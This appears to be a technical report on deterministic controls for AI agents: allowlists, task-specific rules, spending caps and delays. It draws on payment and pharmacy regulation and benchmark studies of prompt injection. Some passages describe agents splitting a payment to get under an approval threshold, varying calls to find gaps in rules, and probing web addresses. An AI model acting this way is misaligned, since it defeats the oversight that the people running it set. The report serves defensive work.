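Suppose the office assistant has one rule for payments: allow a payment if the account is the one registered for that supplier and the amount is at most €5,000. It receives two invoices in the name of the same printing firm, the second from a fraudster.

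| Step | Real invoice | Fraudulent invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Model's call | Pay Lindner Print, "DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00", "1.840,00 €" | Pay Lindner Print, "DE02 1203 0000 0000 2020 51", "1.840,00 €" |
| Standard form | Supplier 417, DE89370400440532013000, EUR 1840.00 | Supplier 417, DE02120300000000202051, EUR 1840.00 |
| Fact from the register | Supplier 417 uses DE89370400440532013000 | The same |
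| Forbid rules | None matches | None matches |
| Allow rule | Matches | Doesn't match, because the account differs |
| Verdict | Allow | Refuse: account not registered for this supplier |
| Next step | The program pays, with a credential for this transfer only | The agent receives the reason, and no money moves |

The calls use the same tool, payee and amount, so a list of permitted tools would have let both through.

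### The theorem and its conditions

Bhattarai and Vu give this procedure a formal version, which they call a finite action calculus:

F = (A, T, P, σ).

A is the set of action types and σ is the allow-or-deny function, both from the first section. T is the type system for the arguments, and P is a set of yes-or-no conditions, such as "the account is in the register". The paper's theorem is that, if σ is "correctly implemented", no model output can cause an action that is outside A or that σ denies.

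Only actions that σ allows can run. An action has an effect only when a trusted adapter makes the real call, and the adapter does so only after σ has returned "allow" for that action. The model proposes actions but can't change σ.

"Correctly implemented" means that σ is deterministic, every action passes through it, and it contains no language model. If σ could return different results for the same input, an agent could resubmit a refused payment until it passed. Saha adds that the input has to include the current state, such as approvals and money already spent, so a deterministic σ can allow a payment in the morning and refuse the same payment in the afternoon.

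Bhattarai and Vu defend the ban on language models with a second theorem. If a model separates instructions from data only by their content, some text has a nonzero chance of making it treat data as an instruction. Their proof sketch relies on the attacker and the model both working with text. They don't estimate how hard such text is to find, so the theorem rules out a guarantee that this never happens, but not a very low failure rate.

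These checks still depend on sound rules and accurate data. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this about their own system, FORGE, in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Bhattarai and Vu list the components a company has to trust: the parser, the policy engine, the part that labels sensitive data, the adapters and the log. An adapter that ignored the currency field could send the wrong payment even if the verdict was correct.

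Bhattarai and Vu also exclude free-form execution, since a "run a command" entry would undo the limits of a finite A. They report no experiments but propose targets for later ones: fewer than 5% of harmless actions blocked, a drop of less than 10% in task success and a median delay under 50 milliseconds. The target for task success is much harder to meet than the one for delay, which is easy. Yu and colleagues' checker takes microseconds, and *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a median of 53 milliseconds for a checker that calls an online service.

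### Where the check can sit

The condition that every action passes through the check depends on where the check is. Each position in the system has its own gaps.

| Place | What a check there can cover | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | The tool name and every argument | Whatever a permitted script does once it starts |
| Network proxy | Calls that cross the network | Tools built into the agent, changes to local files |
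| Operating system | Files, programs and connections | The meaning of a request, such as who receives a payment |
| Credential | The operations and resources a key opens | Most arguments, and any other key the agent finds |
| Receiving service | Every request that reaches the service | The user's reason for the request, effects through other services |

The easiest place to add a check is in the agent software, since many frameworks let developers attach one that runs before each tool call. Uchibeke lists Claude Code, Cursor, LangChain and others that allow this. But the check depends on the framework to call it every time, and it can't inspect what a script such as `report.py` does once it starts.

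A proxy needs no changes to the agent, so it suits products whose code the company can't edit. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built their rule system both as a proxy and as a library inside the agent. They found that only the library can cover the agent's built-in tools.

Operating-system limits, such as a sandbox, apply even to scripts, but they don't control who receives a payment. A credential limits a call regardless of where the call comes from. Its weakness is that someone issues it in advance, usually for an entire type of operation, as PocketOS did with the token its agent later found.

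The receiving service is the last place to stop an action before it takes effect, so a limit there also covers routes the company forgot. *CONTINUITY* (2026) lists some of these routes: a second name for the same tool, direct calls to a service, a browser under the agent's control, shell commands, other agents and recovery procedures. It recommends testing which effects an agent can produce, not only which tools are registered. Services can also have routes around their own checks. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) points out that a checker can refuse a request while an administrative or recovery path still produces the effect.

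For the office assistant, the company should list every way money can leave its account, including the bank's website and any script that holds the bank credentials. The bank can enforce a list of permitted payees on all of them. It can't know which invoice the employee asked the assistant to pay, so the agent software should check that the payment is for that invoice.

Oracle combines several checks in a prototype built on Open Policy Agent (OPA). For example, when a user asks an agent for this month's sales report, the system locks that request for a limited time and checks the agent's actions against it. If the agent tries to delete the report, the attempt fails because nobody asked for it, even though the user has permission to delete files. An attempt to read another team's private report may fit the request but still be blocked by company policy. The storage service then applies its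 own permissions to any action that passes these checks. Oracle reports no measurements of how often the prototype blocks attacks or useful work.

### Rule systems and their results

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One example rule fires before a bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, consults the user. Other responses stop the agent, run a predefined action or make the model reconsider. If no rule applies, the action runs, so AgentSpec works as a denylist by default.

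Its rules did well in tests that the developers knew in advance. The developers wrote the rules by hand from the benchmarks' descriptions of each risk. In a simulated household, an agent without the rules carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a given category of risk, such as breaking objects. With the rules, it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

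Wang and colleagues also report stopping over 90% of unsafe code, but by their own counts the rules flagged 333 of 422 programs, or 79%. The share rises to 91% if two categories are excluded in which the agent's programs did not contain the flaw. Reviewers let 58 of the 333 flagged programs run because they were harmless, so about one flag in six was a false positive.

Progent is closer to an allowlist. Its rules allow or forbid a tool when the arguments meet certain conditions, for example allowing a chat message only if the recipient is Alice. Progent applies forbid rules first and blocks any call that no rule covers. Developers can write the rules, but a language model usually writes them for each task.

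Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles banking, travel, chat and office tasks that contain planted instructions to do something else. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the share of attacks that achieved the attacker's goal from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it reduced that share from 70.3% to 3.9% with little change in completed tasks. Most of the attacks that still worked on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate tools.

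Several groups built successors in 2026. In NOMOS, a language model translates each clause of a written policy into rules that can use only a fixed vocabulary of conditions. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose rules refer to a fixed set of properties, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. A language model drafts the rules, a solver checks them for gaps, and people review them. Both groups compared their systems with Progent.

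| System | Test and agent model | Measured by | Attack success, without → with rules | Tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Shi and colleagues | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Progent | AgentDojo banking, Gemma 4 26B | Yu and colleagues | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| NOMOS | AgentDojo banking, Gemma 4 26B | Yu and colleagues | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
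| Progent | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Zhang and colleagues | 6.1% → 0.8% | 87.8% → 81.6% |
| ActGov | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Zhang and colleagues | 6.1% → 0.0% | 87.8% → 75.5% |
| Progent | AgentDyn, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Zhang and colleagues | 8.6% → 1.4% | 76.7% → 21.7% |
| ActGov | AgentDyn, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Zhang and colleagues | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% |

Every system in the table stops most attacks, but the loss in completed tasks varies widely. Progent lowers the task completion rate by 3 percentage points in its developers' own test and by 55 on AgentDyn, where the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions it finds while working. Each group that compared its own system with Progent found its own better overall, but the comparisons aren't quite even. ActGov's developers refined its rules on half of the attack cases from each benchmark and tested it on the other half,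 while Progent had no such preparation. The banking comparison between Progent and NOMOS has only 16 tasks, so the difference in completed tasks could be due to chance.

Good results in one setting don't carry over to another, and rules that block attacks can also keep the agent from completing its tasks. When Zhang and colleagues applied the rules they had refined on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. With NOMOS, one rule for AgentDojo's chat tasks checked an argument that its tool didn't have, so it never took effect. Fixing the rule cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but it also cut completed tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%. In *CT0* (2026), a cruder guard that matched fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks but reduced the tasks completed under attack from 42 to 18.

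Rules can also improve compliance when nobody is attacking the agent. In simulated airline customer service, 66.3% of an agent's changes violated the airline's written policy without NOMOS, compared with 2.6% with it. Yu and colleagues report that FORGE, whose rules can refer to everything that led up to an action, raised the share of successful runs on six selected customer-service tasks from 58% to 98%.

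Attack success depends on the model as well as the rules. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, only 3% to 11% of attacks succeeded against the four undefended models, which leaves little room for any rule system to show an improvement. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by assuming that the attacker already controls the model. Its test program inserted the malicious call in 609 combinations of task and attack, and 18 attacks still succeeded. Four of the 18 succeeded because the policy lacked an entry for a dangerous combination of actions.

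Uchibeke, whose company APort Technologies develops an authorisation system, ran a live contest with a $5,000 bounty. Attackers manipulated the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, while a similar group had no success in 879 attempts under a restrictive one. This is good evidence that a restrictive policy can stop people who are trying to get past it, but it doesn't show how much legitimate work the policy would have blocked.

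### Rules written for each task

A fixed list has to cover everything the agent might be asked to do, so it is usually too broad for any one task. Progent avoids this by having a model write rules from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. A request to summarise unread mail does not let the agent send any, while "email Alice an update" lets it write to Alice. In Shi and colleagues' tests, these initial rules alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%.

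A user's request often leaves out details that the rules depend on. Yu and colleagues examined the 16 attacks that got past Progent in the banking tasks. Twelve occurred during two user requests, one to pay a bill "like last month" and one to pay a bill saved in a file. Neither request named an account, so the rules couldn't restrict the recipient and allowed payments to the attacker's account. NOMOS stopped these attacks with a fixed rule that money may go only to people the user has named or paid before. The same rule also blocked payment of the genuine bill in the file, because its account appeared nowhere else.

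The office assistant's request to "pay the invoices that came in this week" also doesn't include the account number. A supplier register provides it, so the agent doesn't have to take it from the invoice.

Progent tries to fill such gaps by updating the rules as the agent learns more, and this gives up some independence. A model first decides whether an update might be needed without seeing the latest tool result. If so, it reads the result, which an attacker may have written, and proposes new rules. A solver, a program that can settle logical questions about all possible calls, then compares the old rules P with the new rules P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the update is a narrowing when

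A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and an expansion otherwise. Narrowings take effect automatically, and expansions need approval. The set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink between approvals. Just 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests were expansions, so the burden on a human approver would be small.

The solver can establish that the rules have expanded, but not whether the task justifies the expansion. An approver has to judge that, and in Shi and colleagues' main tests, a setting approved every expansion automatically. The 1.0% attack success rate therefore measures how well GPT-4o wrote the rules and is little evidence of how much protection the solver provides. When people reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, attack success fell to 0%, although the test assumed reviewers with strong security awareness. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026)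 also raises the concern that text planted in a tool result may cause the update mechanism to relax its limits.

A company can keep the flexibility by placing task rules inside a fixed outer list, but the way it combines the two matters. Progent consults the company's general rules first and passes any call they don't mention to the task's rules. Shi and colleagues state that the combination never allows more than the general rules do. Their algorithm guarantees only that nothing the company has explicitly forbidden can run. A call that nobody at the company foresaw will run if the model-written rules allow it, so the company's own list no longer denies by default. Requiring both sets of rules to allow the call, as Oracle's prototype does, avoids this:

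permitted calls = A(company) ∩ A(task).

Using a model to write rules once, before deployment, gives up less, because people and programs can check the rules. That check is necessary, since 29 of the 79 candidate rules that a model extracted from the airline's policy could not work as written. A retail policy required identifying the customer before doing anything else, but the resulting rule blocked the tools for identifying customers, so no conversation could have got past the first step. Yu and colleagues caught such errors by comparing the rules with the tool descriptions.

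Another mistake was harder to find because the rule ran without errors. A telecoms policy told staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model wrote a rule that blocked payment requests when the bill was overdue. Replaying old conversations exposed the mistake, because the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in the successful ones.

### Outages, late changes and retries

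If the checker is down, the safest response is to run nothing, which engineers call failing closed. Saha recommends this and describes two alternatives that a company has to choose explicitly. The company can let the agent continue with a stored list of harmless actions or let everything through. The stored list suits the office assistant, which could still look up invoices and save drafts while payments wait. Letting everything through would give an attacker a reason to crash the checker.

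A single rule can also fail open, letting an action through when a check can't be completed. If the register of accounts is offline, the program can't establish that an account is unregistered, so the rule "forbid payments to unregistered accounts" doesn't block the payment. The rule "allow payments only to registered accounts" does block it, because the program can't confirm that the account is registered. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer the second form for approvals and authorisations.

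An action can also change after the check. If a permission specifies only "one payment", a faulty or hostile program could get approval to pay one account and then pay another. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) therefore binds each permission to the exact effect, including the recipient and the period, and lets the program use it only once. Saha's current draft lacks this binding and relies on the program to run the same action it submitted for checking.

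The facts behind a verdict may change before the action runs, even if the action itself doesn't. For example, an employee might remove a supplier from the register just after the checker approves a payment to it. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (2026) notes that OPA and Cedar both leave a gap between the check and the action, because they return a decision and another system acts on it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) closes this gap by making the receiving service repeat the check within the same operation that makes the change. A database can do this, but a bank won't consult the company's supplier register. For payments, the company can at least make each permission expire after a few seconds.

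A refused agent usually tries something else. Progent's default message gives the reason for the refusal and tells the agent to "try other tools or arguments" and continue with the task. An agent can often recover this way, but the same advice encourages an overeager one to look for a way around the rule. It may find a gap by varying its calls, though repeating an identical call will fail unless the facts change. Progent's rules can also stop the agent or ask the user, which is a better response to a refused payment than suggesting another attempt. The company could also have the program stop the session after a few such refusals.

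Retrying an allowed action can be more dangerous than the first attempt. If the connection to the bank breaks during a transfer, the program has no confirmation of whether the money moved, and a second attempt may pay the supplier twice. Saha forbids another attempt unless the program can establish that the first had no effect, and recommends sending the bank a reference derived from the permission so that the bank can detect a duplicate. NOMOS similarly limits each human approval to one attempt, so a retry after a failure needs a new approval.

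## Limits on amount, rate and running total: evidence from payments

The office assistant's payment rule applies to each payment separately, requiring that the account be in the supplier register and the amount be at most €5,000. Suppose a fraudster persuades an employee to register a false supplier and then sends invoices for €4,900 each. The rule allows all of these payments, however many there are. Banks have the same problem with stolen cards, and they limit the damage by capping the amount, rate and running total of payments.

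### How much the company can lose before anyone notices

A cap per action limits the size of each payment. A rate cap limits how many payments the assistant can make in an hour, and a running total limits the sum over a longer period. Together they give an upper bound on the loss:

loss ≤ min(B, c × r × T).

B is the running total, c is the cap per payment, r is the number of payments allowed per hour, and T is the number of hours until someone notices and stops the agent. T must be rounded up to a whole hour, because an attacker can use a whole hour's allowance in the first minute.

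Suppose the company allows €5,000 per payment, two payments an hour and €30,000 in any seven days.

| Someone notices after | c × r × T | Most the company can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| 8 hours | €80,000 | €30,000 |
| 63 hours (Friday 6 p.m. to Monday 9 a.m.) | €630,000 | €30,000 |
| 63 hours, with no running total | €630,000 | €630,000 |

With these numbers, detection reduces the worst case only if it takes less than three hours. After that, the limit on the running total determines the worst case, and the cap per payment no longer affects it. The cap per payment is still useful against single mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point that turns €1,840 into €184,000.

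The rate cap is harder to set because invoices arrive in batches. At two payments an hour, a batch of twelve takes most of a working day. Suppliers who expect their money within 30 days won't mind, but an agent that answers customers' emails would be useless under the same cap.

The period of the running total also matters. If the total restarted every Monday, a fraudster could take €30,000 on Sunday evening and another €30,000 the next morning. Limiting the total over any seven days prevents this, but still allows another €30,000 every seven days. If the company learns of the fraud only from a supplier's reminder a month later, the fraudster could have taken the full amount five times, or €150,000.

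In a busy week the assistant may reach the €30,000 limit with genuine invoices, and an attacker could use up the allowance just to stop the company from paying its suppliers. The program should therefore escalate any payment that would exceed the limit to a person instead of refusing it.

If a company gives each agent its own budget, the maximum loss grows with the number of agents. Forty agents with €30,000 each can lose €1.2 million in a week, and one planted instruction in a shared mailbox might reach all of them. A shared weekly limit brings the maximum back to €30,000, but only if the program reserves the money before it pays. Otherwise two agents can both see that €28,000 has been spent, each pay €2,000, and take the total to €32,000. An agent that can start other agents should have to divide its own budget among them.

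### Payment limits in European law

European law has used such limits since September 2019. Payment firms must generally apply strong customer authentication to electronic payments, which means checking independent proofs of two of these three kinds: something the payer knows (such as a PIN), something the payer has (such as a phone), and a physical trait (such as a fingerprint). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets firms skip this step for some payments, and several of the exemptions depend on the amount.

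| Payment | Cap per payment | Cap since the last authentication | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contactless, in a shop | €50 | €150 in earlier payments, or five payments | General fraud monitoring |
| Low-value, online | €30 | €100 in earlier payments, or five payments | General fraud monitoring |
| Low-risk, online | €100, €250 or €500 | None | A low fraud rate at the firm, and a real-time risk check |

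Amendments up to September 2023 changed the rules on access to account information but left these amounts alone.

The limits on running totals for contactless and low-value payments count only earlier payments, so the last payment can take the total over the limit. A thief who has spent €150 with a stolen card can still make one more payment of €50, for a total of €200 without a PIN. A company that sets its own limit on a running total should include the proposed payment in the sum.

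For low-risk online payments, the cap depends on how much fraud the firm has had:

| Cap per payment | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The rate is the value of fraudulent online payments divided by the value of all online payments of that type over 90 days. It includes authenticated payments and fraud where the firm recovers the money. A firm whose rate exceeds the limit for two quarters in a row must stop using the exemption in that range, and may resume only after a quarter at or below the limit. Auditors check the calculation every year.

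A company could raise and lower an agent's budget in the same way, but a small company makes too few payments to measure such low fraud rates. The office assistant pays twelve invoices a week, or 624 a year, so one fraudulent payment of average size would put its fraud rate at 0.16%, above every rate in the table. A year without fraud would be weak evidence of a low rate, because it is statistically compatible with a true rate of almost 0.5%.

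The regulation also has an exemption that lets a bank skip authentication for payments to anyone on a customer's list of trusted payees. The customer authenticates when adding someone to the list, so the strict check applies to changes in the list rather than to each payment. The supplier register works similarly, in that the company lets its assistant pay suppliers but not edit their account numbers.

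### Fraud under the European limits

The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank publish joint figures on payment fraud. The EBA's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) puts fraudulent payments in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024. That was 17% more than in 2023 but only about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

Two exemptions with similar caps had very different fraud rates in the second half of 2024. Fraud on contactless card payments in shops rounded to 0.00% of their value, while on low-value online card payments it was 0.11%, over three times the 2024 rate for card payments as a whole. The most likely reason is that a contactless thief needs the card itself, whereas criminals can steal thousands of card numbers and test them with software. A €30 cap limits the loss on each card, but a thief with 10,000 numbers has 10,000 separate allowances.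 An attacker with many separately funded agents likewise has a separate allowance for each one.

The number of allowances a customer has depends on what each running total is attached to. A submission to the EBA argued for a separate count for each device or token (the substitute card number stored on a phone). A customer with the same card on a phone and a watch would then have two allowances.

Comparing exempt payments with authenticated ones doesn't show what authentication achieves, because firms choose which payments to exempt. Card payments within the area had twice as much fraud without authentication as with it, but credit transfers had more fraud with authentication than without. The EBA attributes the credit transfer result to firms exempting transfers that offer little to a fraudster, such as those between a customer's own accounts.

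About 0.004% of the value of transfers to trusted payees was fraudulent in 2024, compared with 0.001% for credit transfers in general. The figures don't show why, but a fraudster who gets onto the list of trusted payees can receive payments with no further authentication. Any company that relies on a register could face a similar risk.

Cases in which the fraudster manipulated the payer into making the transfer made up 74% of the value of credit transfer fraud in 2024, up from 65% in 2023. Authentication does little to stop this kind of fraud because the real customer completes the checks. A cap still limits the loss because it doesn't depend on the customer's judgement. It would likewise limit the loss if an employee were deceived into approving an agent's payments.

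### The UK's contactless limit

The UK kept the European rules after leaving the EU, with higher amounts. From October 2021, a contactless payment could be up to £100, and the cardholder had to enter a PIN after £300 in total or five contactless payments. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, removed both limits on 19 March 2026, as Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped* reports. Banks with strong fraud controls can now set their own limits.

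In support of this, the FCA's *Proposed contactless changes could increase convenience for consumers* (2025) cited an estimate that fraud takes about 1.3p of every £100 spent by contactless, compared with 6p for all unauthorised fraud. Those losses occurred while the caps were in force, so they are weak evidence of what would happen without them. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported that its members wanted to keep the £100 limit, expecting a higher one to bring little economic benefit and to encourage card theft. But they broadly supported removing the running-total limits from the regulation so that each bank could set its own.

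The FCA expected most banks to keep the £100 limit for now, so the change doesn't yet show what happens without caps either. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the FCA tells banks in its guidance to monitor their fraud rates for contactless payments, since a significant rise could mean that they are using the exemption where it doesn't apply. It also suggests letting customers choose a lower limit. Employees who run agents could similarly be allowed to lower the company's limit, but not raise it.

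### Splitting a large payment into small ones

People get around a threshold by splitting one large transaction into several small ones. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, though customers may deposit any amount. Someone who wants to avoid the report can deposit $9,500 today and $9,500 tomorrow.

To counter this, US banks must add together the cash transactions they know one person has made on the same day. Congress also made it a separate crime, called structuring, to split transactions to avoid the report. The penalty is up to five years in prison, even if the person earned the cash legally.

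A company can't rely on the second defence with an agent, because the threat of prison doesn't deter it. Suppose payments above €1,000 need an employee's approval, and the office assistant receives a genuine invoice for €2,700. The program replies that the amount is too high without approval. To get the invoice paid, the assistant might then split it into three payments of €900, even with no attacker involved.

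To prevent this, the program should add up everything paid against an invoice and compare that sum with the threshold. An attacker can respond by submitting several invoices, so the company also needs a total for each supplier. If the attacker controls several suppliers, only the total across all of them still works. Each wider total also catches more honest payments, such as those to a supplier who sends many small bills.

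Splitting payments over time is harder to stop because every running total eventually resets. A fake supplier who bills €900 a month stays under all the limits in this example and takes €10,800 a year. The company needs another check, such as comparing invoices with orders and deliveries. It can also search the log for clusters of payments just below a threshold.

### Delay as a cap on speed

A delay doesn't reduce the number of payments, but it gives people time to cancel them. If the bank holds each payment for D hours and the company can cancel it during that time, the bound becomes

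loss ≤ min(B, c × r × max(0, T − D)).

With a 24-hour hold, the office assistant's company loses nothing if someone notices the fraud within a day. If the fraud starts on Friday evening and nobody checks until Monday, the payments from the first 39 hours have already gone out, and the loss can reach the full €30,000. A 72-hour hold would cover the weekend. As with any undo, the assistant must not be able to switch the hold off.

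Banks use delays selectively because most customers want their payments to arrive quickly. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. In Singapore, banks impose a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours after a customer activates a security token on a new device. During that time the customer can't add payees or raise transfer limits, which are steps a thief needs to take first, but everyday payments continue as usual.

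The effect of such holds is hard to measure. In October 2024 the UK also began requiring banks to refund most victims of this kind of fraud, which gave banks a strong reason to improve all their defences at once. A fall in losses after that month would therefore not show that the holds caused it.

For the office assistant, a delay on payments to new suppliers would probably have the fewest drawbacks. The company could wait three working days before the first payment to a newly registered account and have an employee phone the supplier in the meantime, using a number from an earlier contract rather than the invoice.

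### Mandates and capped cards for shopping agents

Payment companies have built similar limits for agents that shop. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses mandates, which are statements of what the user has authorised, cryptographically signed so that any later change can be detected. If the user is present, they sign the exact basket and price. If the agent will buy later, for example when concert tickets go on sale, the user signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a price limit and a time.

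The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released the same month, limits the means of payment instead. The agent's side passes the seller a token that works only for that seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry time. Companies can get a similar effect with virtual cards, which many issuers let them restrict to one purchase, a maximum amount or certain types of merchant.

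Both methods keep the limit outside the model. If planted text leads an agent to buy from a different shop, a token for the original seller won't work there. A signed basket resembles a rule in the European Commission's regulation that makes an authentication code for an online payment valid only for the amount and payee the customer agreed to. The regulation also lets one code approve several payments if it is tied to their total and to the named payees, which would suit an employee who approves a week's invoices together.

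An intent mandate gives weaker protection than a signed basket because the agent chooses the purchase within the mandate's limits. A €200 limit for tickets allows the agent to buy a €200 ticket when the same seat costs €80 elsewhere. Single-use tokens also need a limit on the running total. If the agent can request new €200 tokens without restriction, the limit on each token does not cap the total loss.

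### A running total of an agent's activity

Many actions besides payments also do harm through repetition. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of planted text in a log that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline. *RATION* therefore keeps running totals of what an agent does during a task, an idea that goes back to a 2004 proposal for access to classified information.

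Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and extracts any limits in it, such as a named recipient, a maximum of $200 per transfer or a maximum of three emails. It also assigns the request to a category of similar tasks, such as payments or scheduling. Each category has a list of tools that the agent used in earlier runs, and thresholds for three totals:

- all tool calls
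- calls that change data or contact an outside party
- tokens used.

By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile of earlier harmless runs, so about one harmless run in twenty will exceed it. A fixed program then checks every call against the rules and updates the totals.

The program blocks any call that breaks one of the user's stated limits or uses a tool outside the list. When a call would exceed one of the three activity thresholds, the program only holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider whether the task requires it, and multiplies the threshold by 1.5. The agent may then propose the same call again. An agent with a threshold of 10 data-changing calls could therefore make 100 of them after six interruptions. These thresholds may bring a confused agent back to its task, but they don't limit the harm a persistent one can do. Du and colleagues suggest asking the user instead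 of the agent when a user is available.

They tested the system on four benchmarks with planted instructions.

| Benchmark | Agent model | Attack success, without → with RATION | Tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | GPT-5.4 | 38.7% → 16.5% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4.1 | 53.7% → 1.4% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 62.5% → 0.0% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | GPT-4.1 | 46.8% → 0.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

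The losses in completed tasks are small, and on AgentDyn they are within the margin of error. Progent again did badly on AgentDyn, completing only 6.7% of the tasks. Neither model was among the newest, and Du and colleagues chose them partly because attacks on them still worked.

Most of the protection came from ordinary rules about single calls. On AgentDyn, the user's limits on single calls reduced attack success from 53.7% to 22.4%. Adding the user's limits on totals reduced it to 9.1%, and adding the list of tools reduced it to 5.9%. The three activity thresholds then reduced it to 1.4%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. In DTap's telecoms tasks, the activity thresholds stopped no further attacks. Limits on totals therefore seem to be more useful when the user states them than when they are inferred from past behaviour.

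Results also varied by type of work. With GPT-5.4 on DTap, attack success fell from 40.6% to 4.0% in customer service, but only from 48.5% to 39.4% in medical tasks. It was still 35.3% in programming tasks.

When attackers could adapt their text to the defence over as many as 200 attempts per task, their success rate in the telecoms tasks rose from 6.4% to 15.7%. All successful attacks from this search altered the tool descriptions, which the design assumes an attacker can't do. In one case, a false billing rule in a description made the agent report a bill of $75.89 as $80. No limit on tool calls could have caught this, because the agent made the right call and then gave the wrong answer. Restoring the original descriptions cut the success rate to 1.2%.

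The system also helped when nobody was attacking. In 12 tasks where a web page was missing, the undefended agent behaved unsafely in 83.3% of runs, usually by probing other addresses on the site. With *RATION*, the agent behaved unsafely in none. Twelve tasks is a small sample, but a rule for single calls easily misses this kind of overeagerness, since trying one more address looks reasonable each time.

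The thresholds need a history of similar requests. When Du and colleagues replaced past requests with artificial ones, the share of tasks completed on ASB fell from 80% to 48%, though attack success stayed at zero. The system also continues the task without the user's limits if the language model twice produces invalid output when extracting them. A company that uses this design for payments should stop the task instead.

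*RATION*'s totals reset with each new task. If the office assistant handles each week's invoices as a new task, a fraudster who adds one false invoice a week will hardly change any week's total. The company would still need its own running total across all tasks and agents. That total would have to be in euros, because a €5 payment and a €5,000 payment each count as one call under the activity thresholds.

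## Restricting by category: evidence from pharmacy dispensing

A drug's legal category determines whether a pharmacist may supply it again, how often and on whose authority, whereas payment limits depend on the amount of money being moved. Governments have changed some of these pharmacy rules nationwide on a single day, which has let researchers measure how doctors and patients responded.

### Rules that follow the drug

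A refill is another supply of a drug on the same prescription, without a new decision by the prescriber. In the United States, the number of refills allowed depends on the drug's schedule under the Controlled Substances Act.

| Category | Example | Repeat supply |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule II | Fentanyl | No refills, though a doctor may write several prescriptions at once that cover up to 90 days in total |
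| Schedules III and IV | Diazepam | At most five refills, all within six months of the prescription's date |
| Not controlled | Warfarin | Refills as the prescriber authorises and, in most states, an emergency refill without the prescriber |

The Act, as reproduced on OpenJurist, bans refills for schedule II drugs and limits them for schedules III and IV. The US Drug Enforcement Administration's *Section 1306.22 Refilling of prescriptions* also requires pharmacists to note each refill on the back of the prescription or in another record, so the refills can be counted. The 90-day exception in LegalFix's *§ 1306.12* spares patients with long-term conditions a monthly appointment, but the pharmacy still dispenses the drug in separate lots.

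A pharmacist applies the same limits to a surgeon with thirty years' experience and to a doctor in a first job. Trust still matters, since only licensed people can prescribe, but no level of trust permits a refill of a schedule II drug. An allowlist works the same way if the rule on account numbers stays the same when the office assistant gets a newer, better model.

Most US states let a pharmacist supply more of a medicine without authorisation when a patient runs out and nobody can reach the prescriber, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which assesses an AI system that renews prescriptions. In Utah, the patient must already be taking the drug, the pharmacy must have it on file, and it can't be a controlled substance. The pharmacist can supply 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed. A mistaken emergency refill therefore mostly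 repeats something a prescriber once approved. A similar rule could let the office assistant repeat last month's rent payment once, to the same account, when no employee is available to approve payments.

### Hydrocodone moves to a stricter schedule

Hydrocodone is an opioid painkiller that American doctors mostly prescribe in tablets that also contain paracetamol (acetaminophen). The original Act put pure hydrocodone in schedule II but left the combinations in schedule III. *Dramatic Drop in Hydrocodone Combo Prescriptions After DEA Rescheduling* (Mezher, 2016) traces the long argument over moving them. The DEA asked the health department for a recommendation in 2004, the department advised against a change in 2008, and an expert panel voted 19 to 10 in favour in 2013. The combinations moved to schedule II on October 6, 2014, and new prescriptions could no longer include refills.

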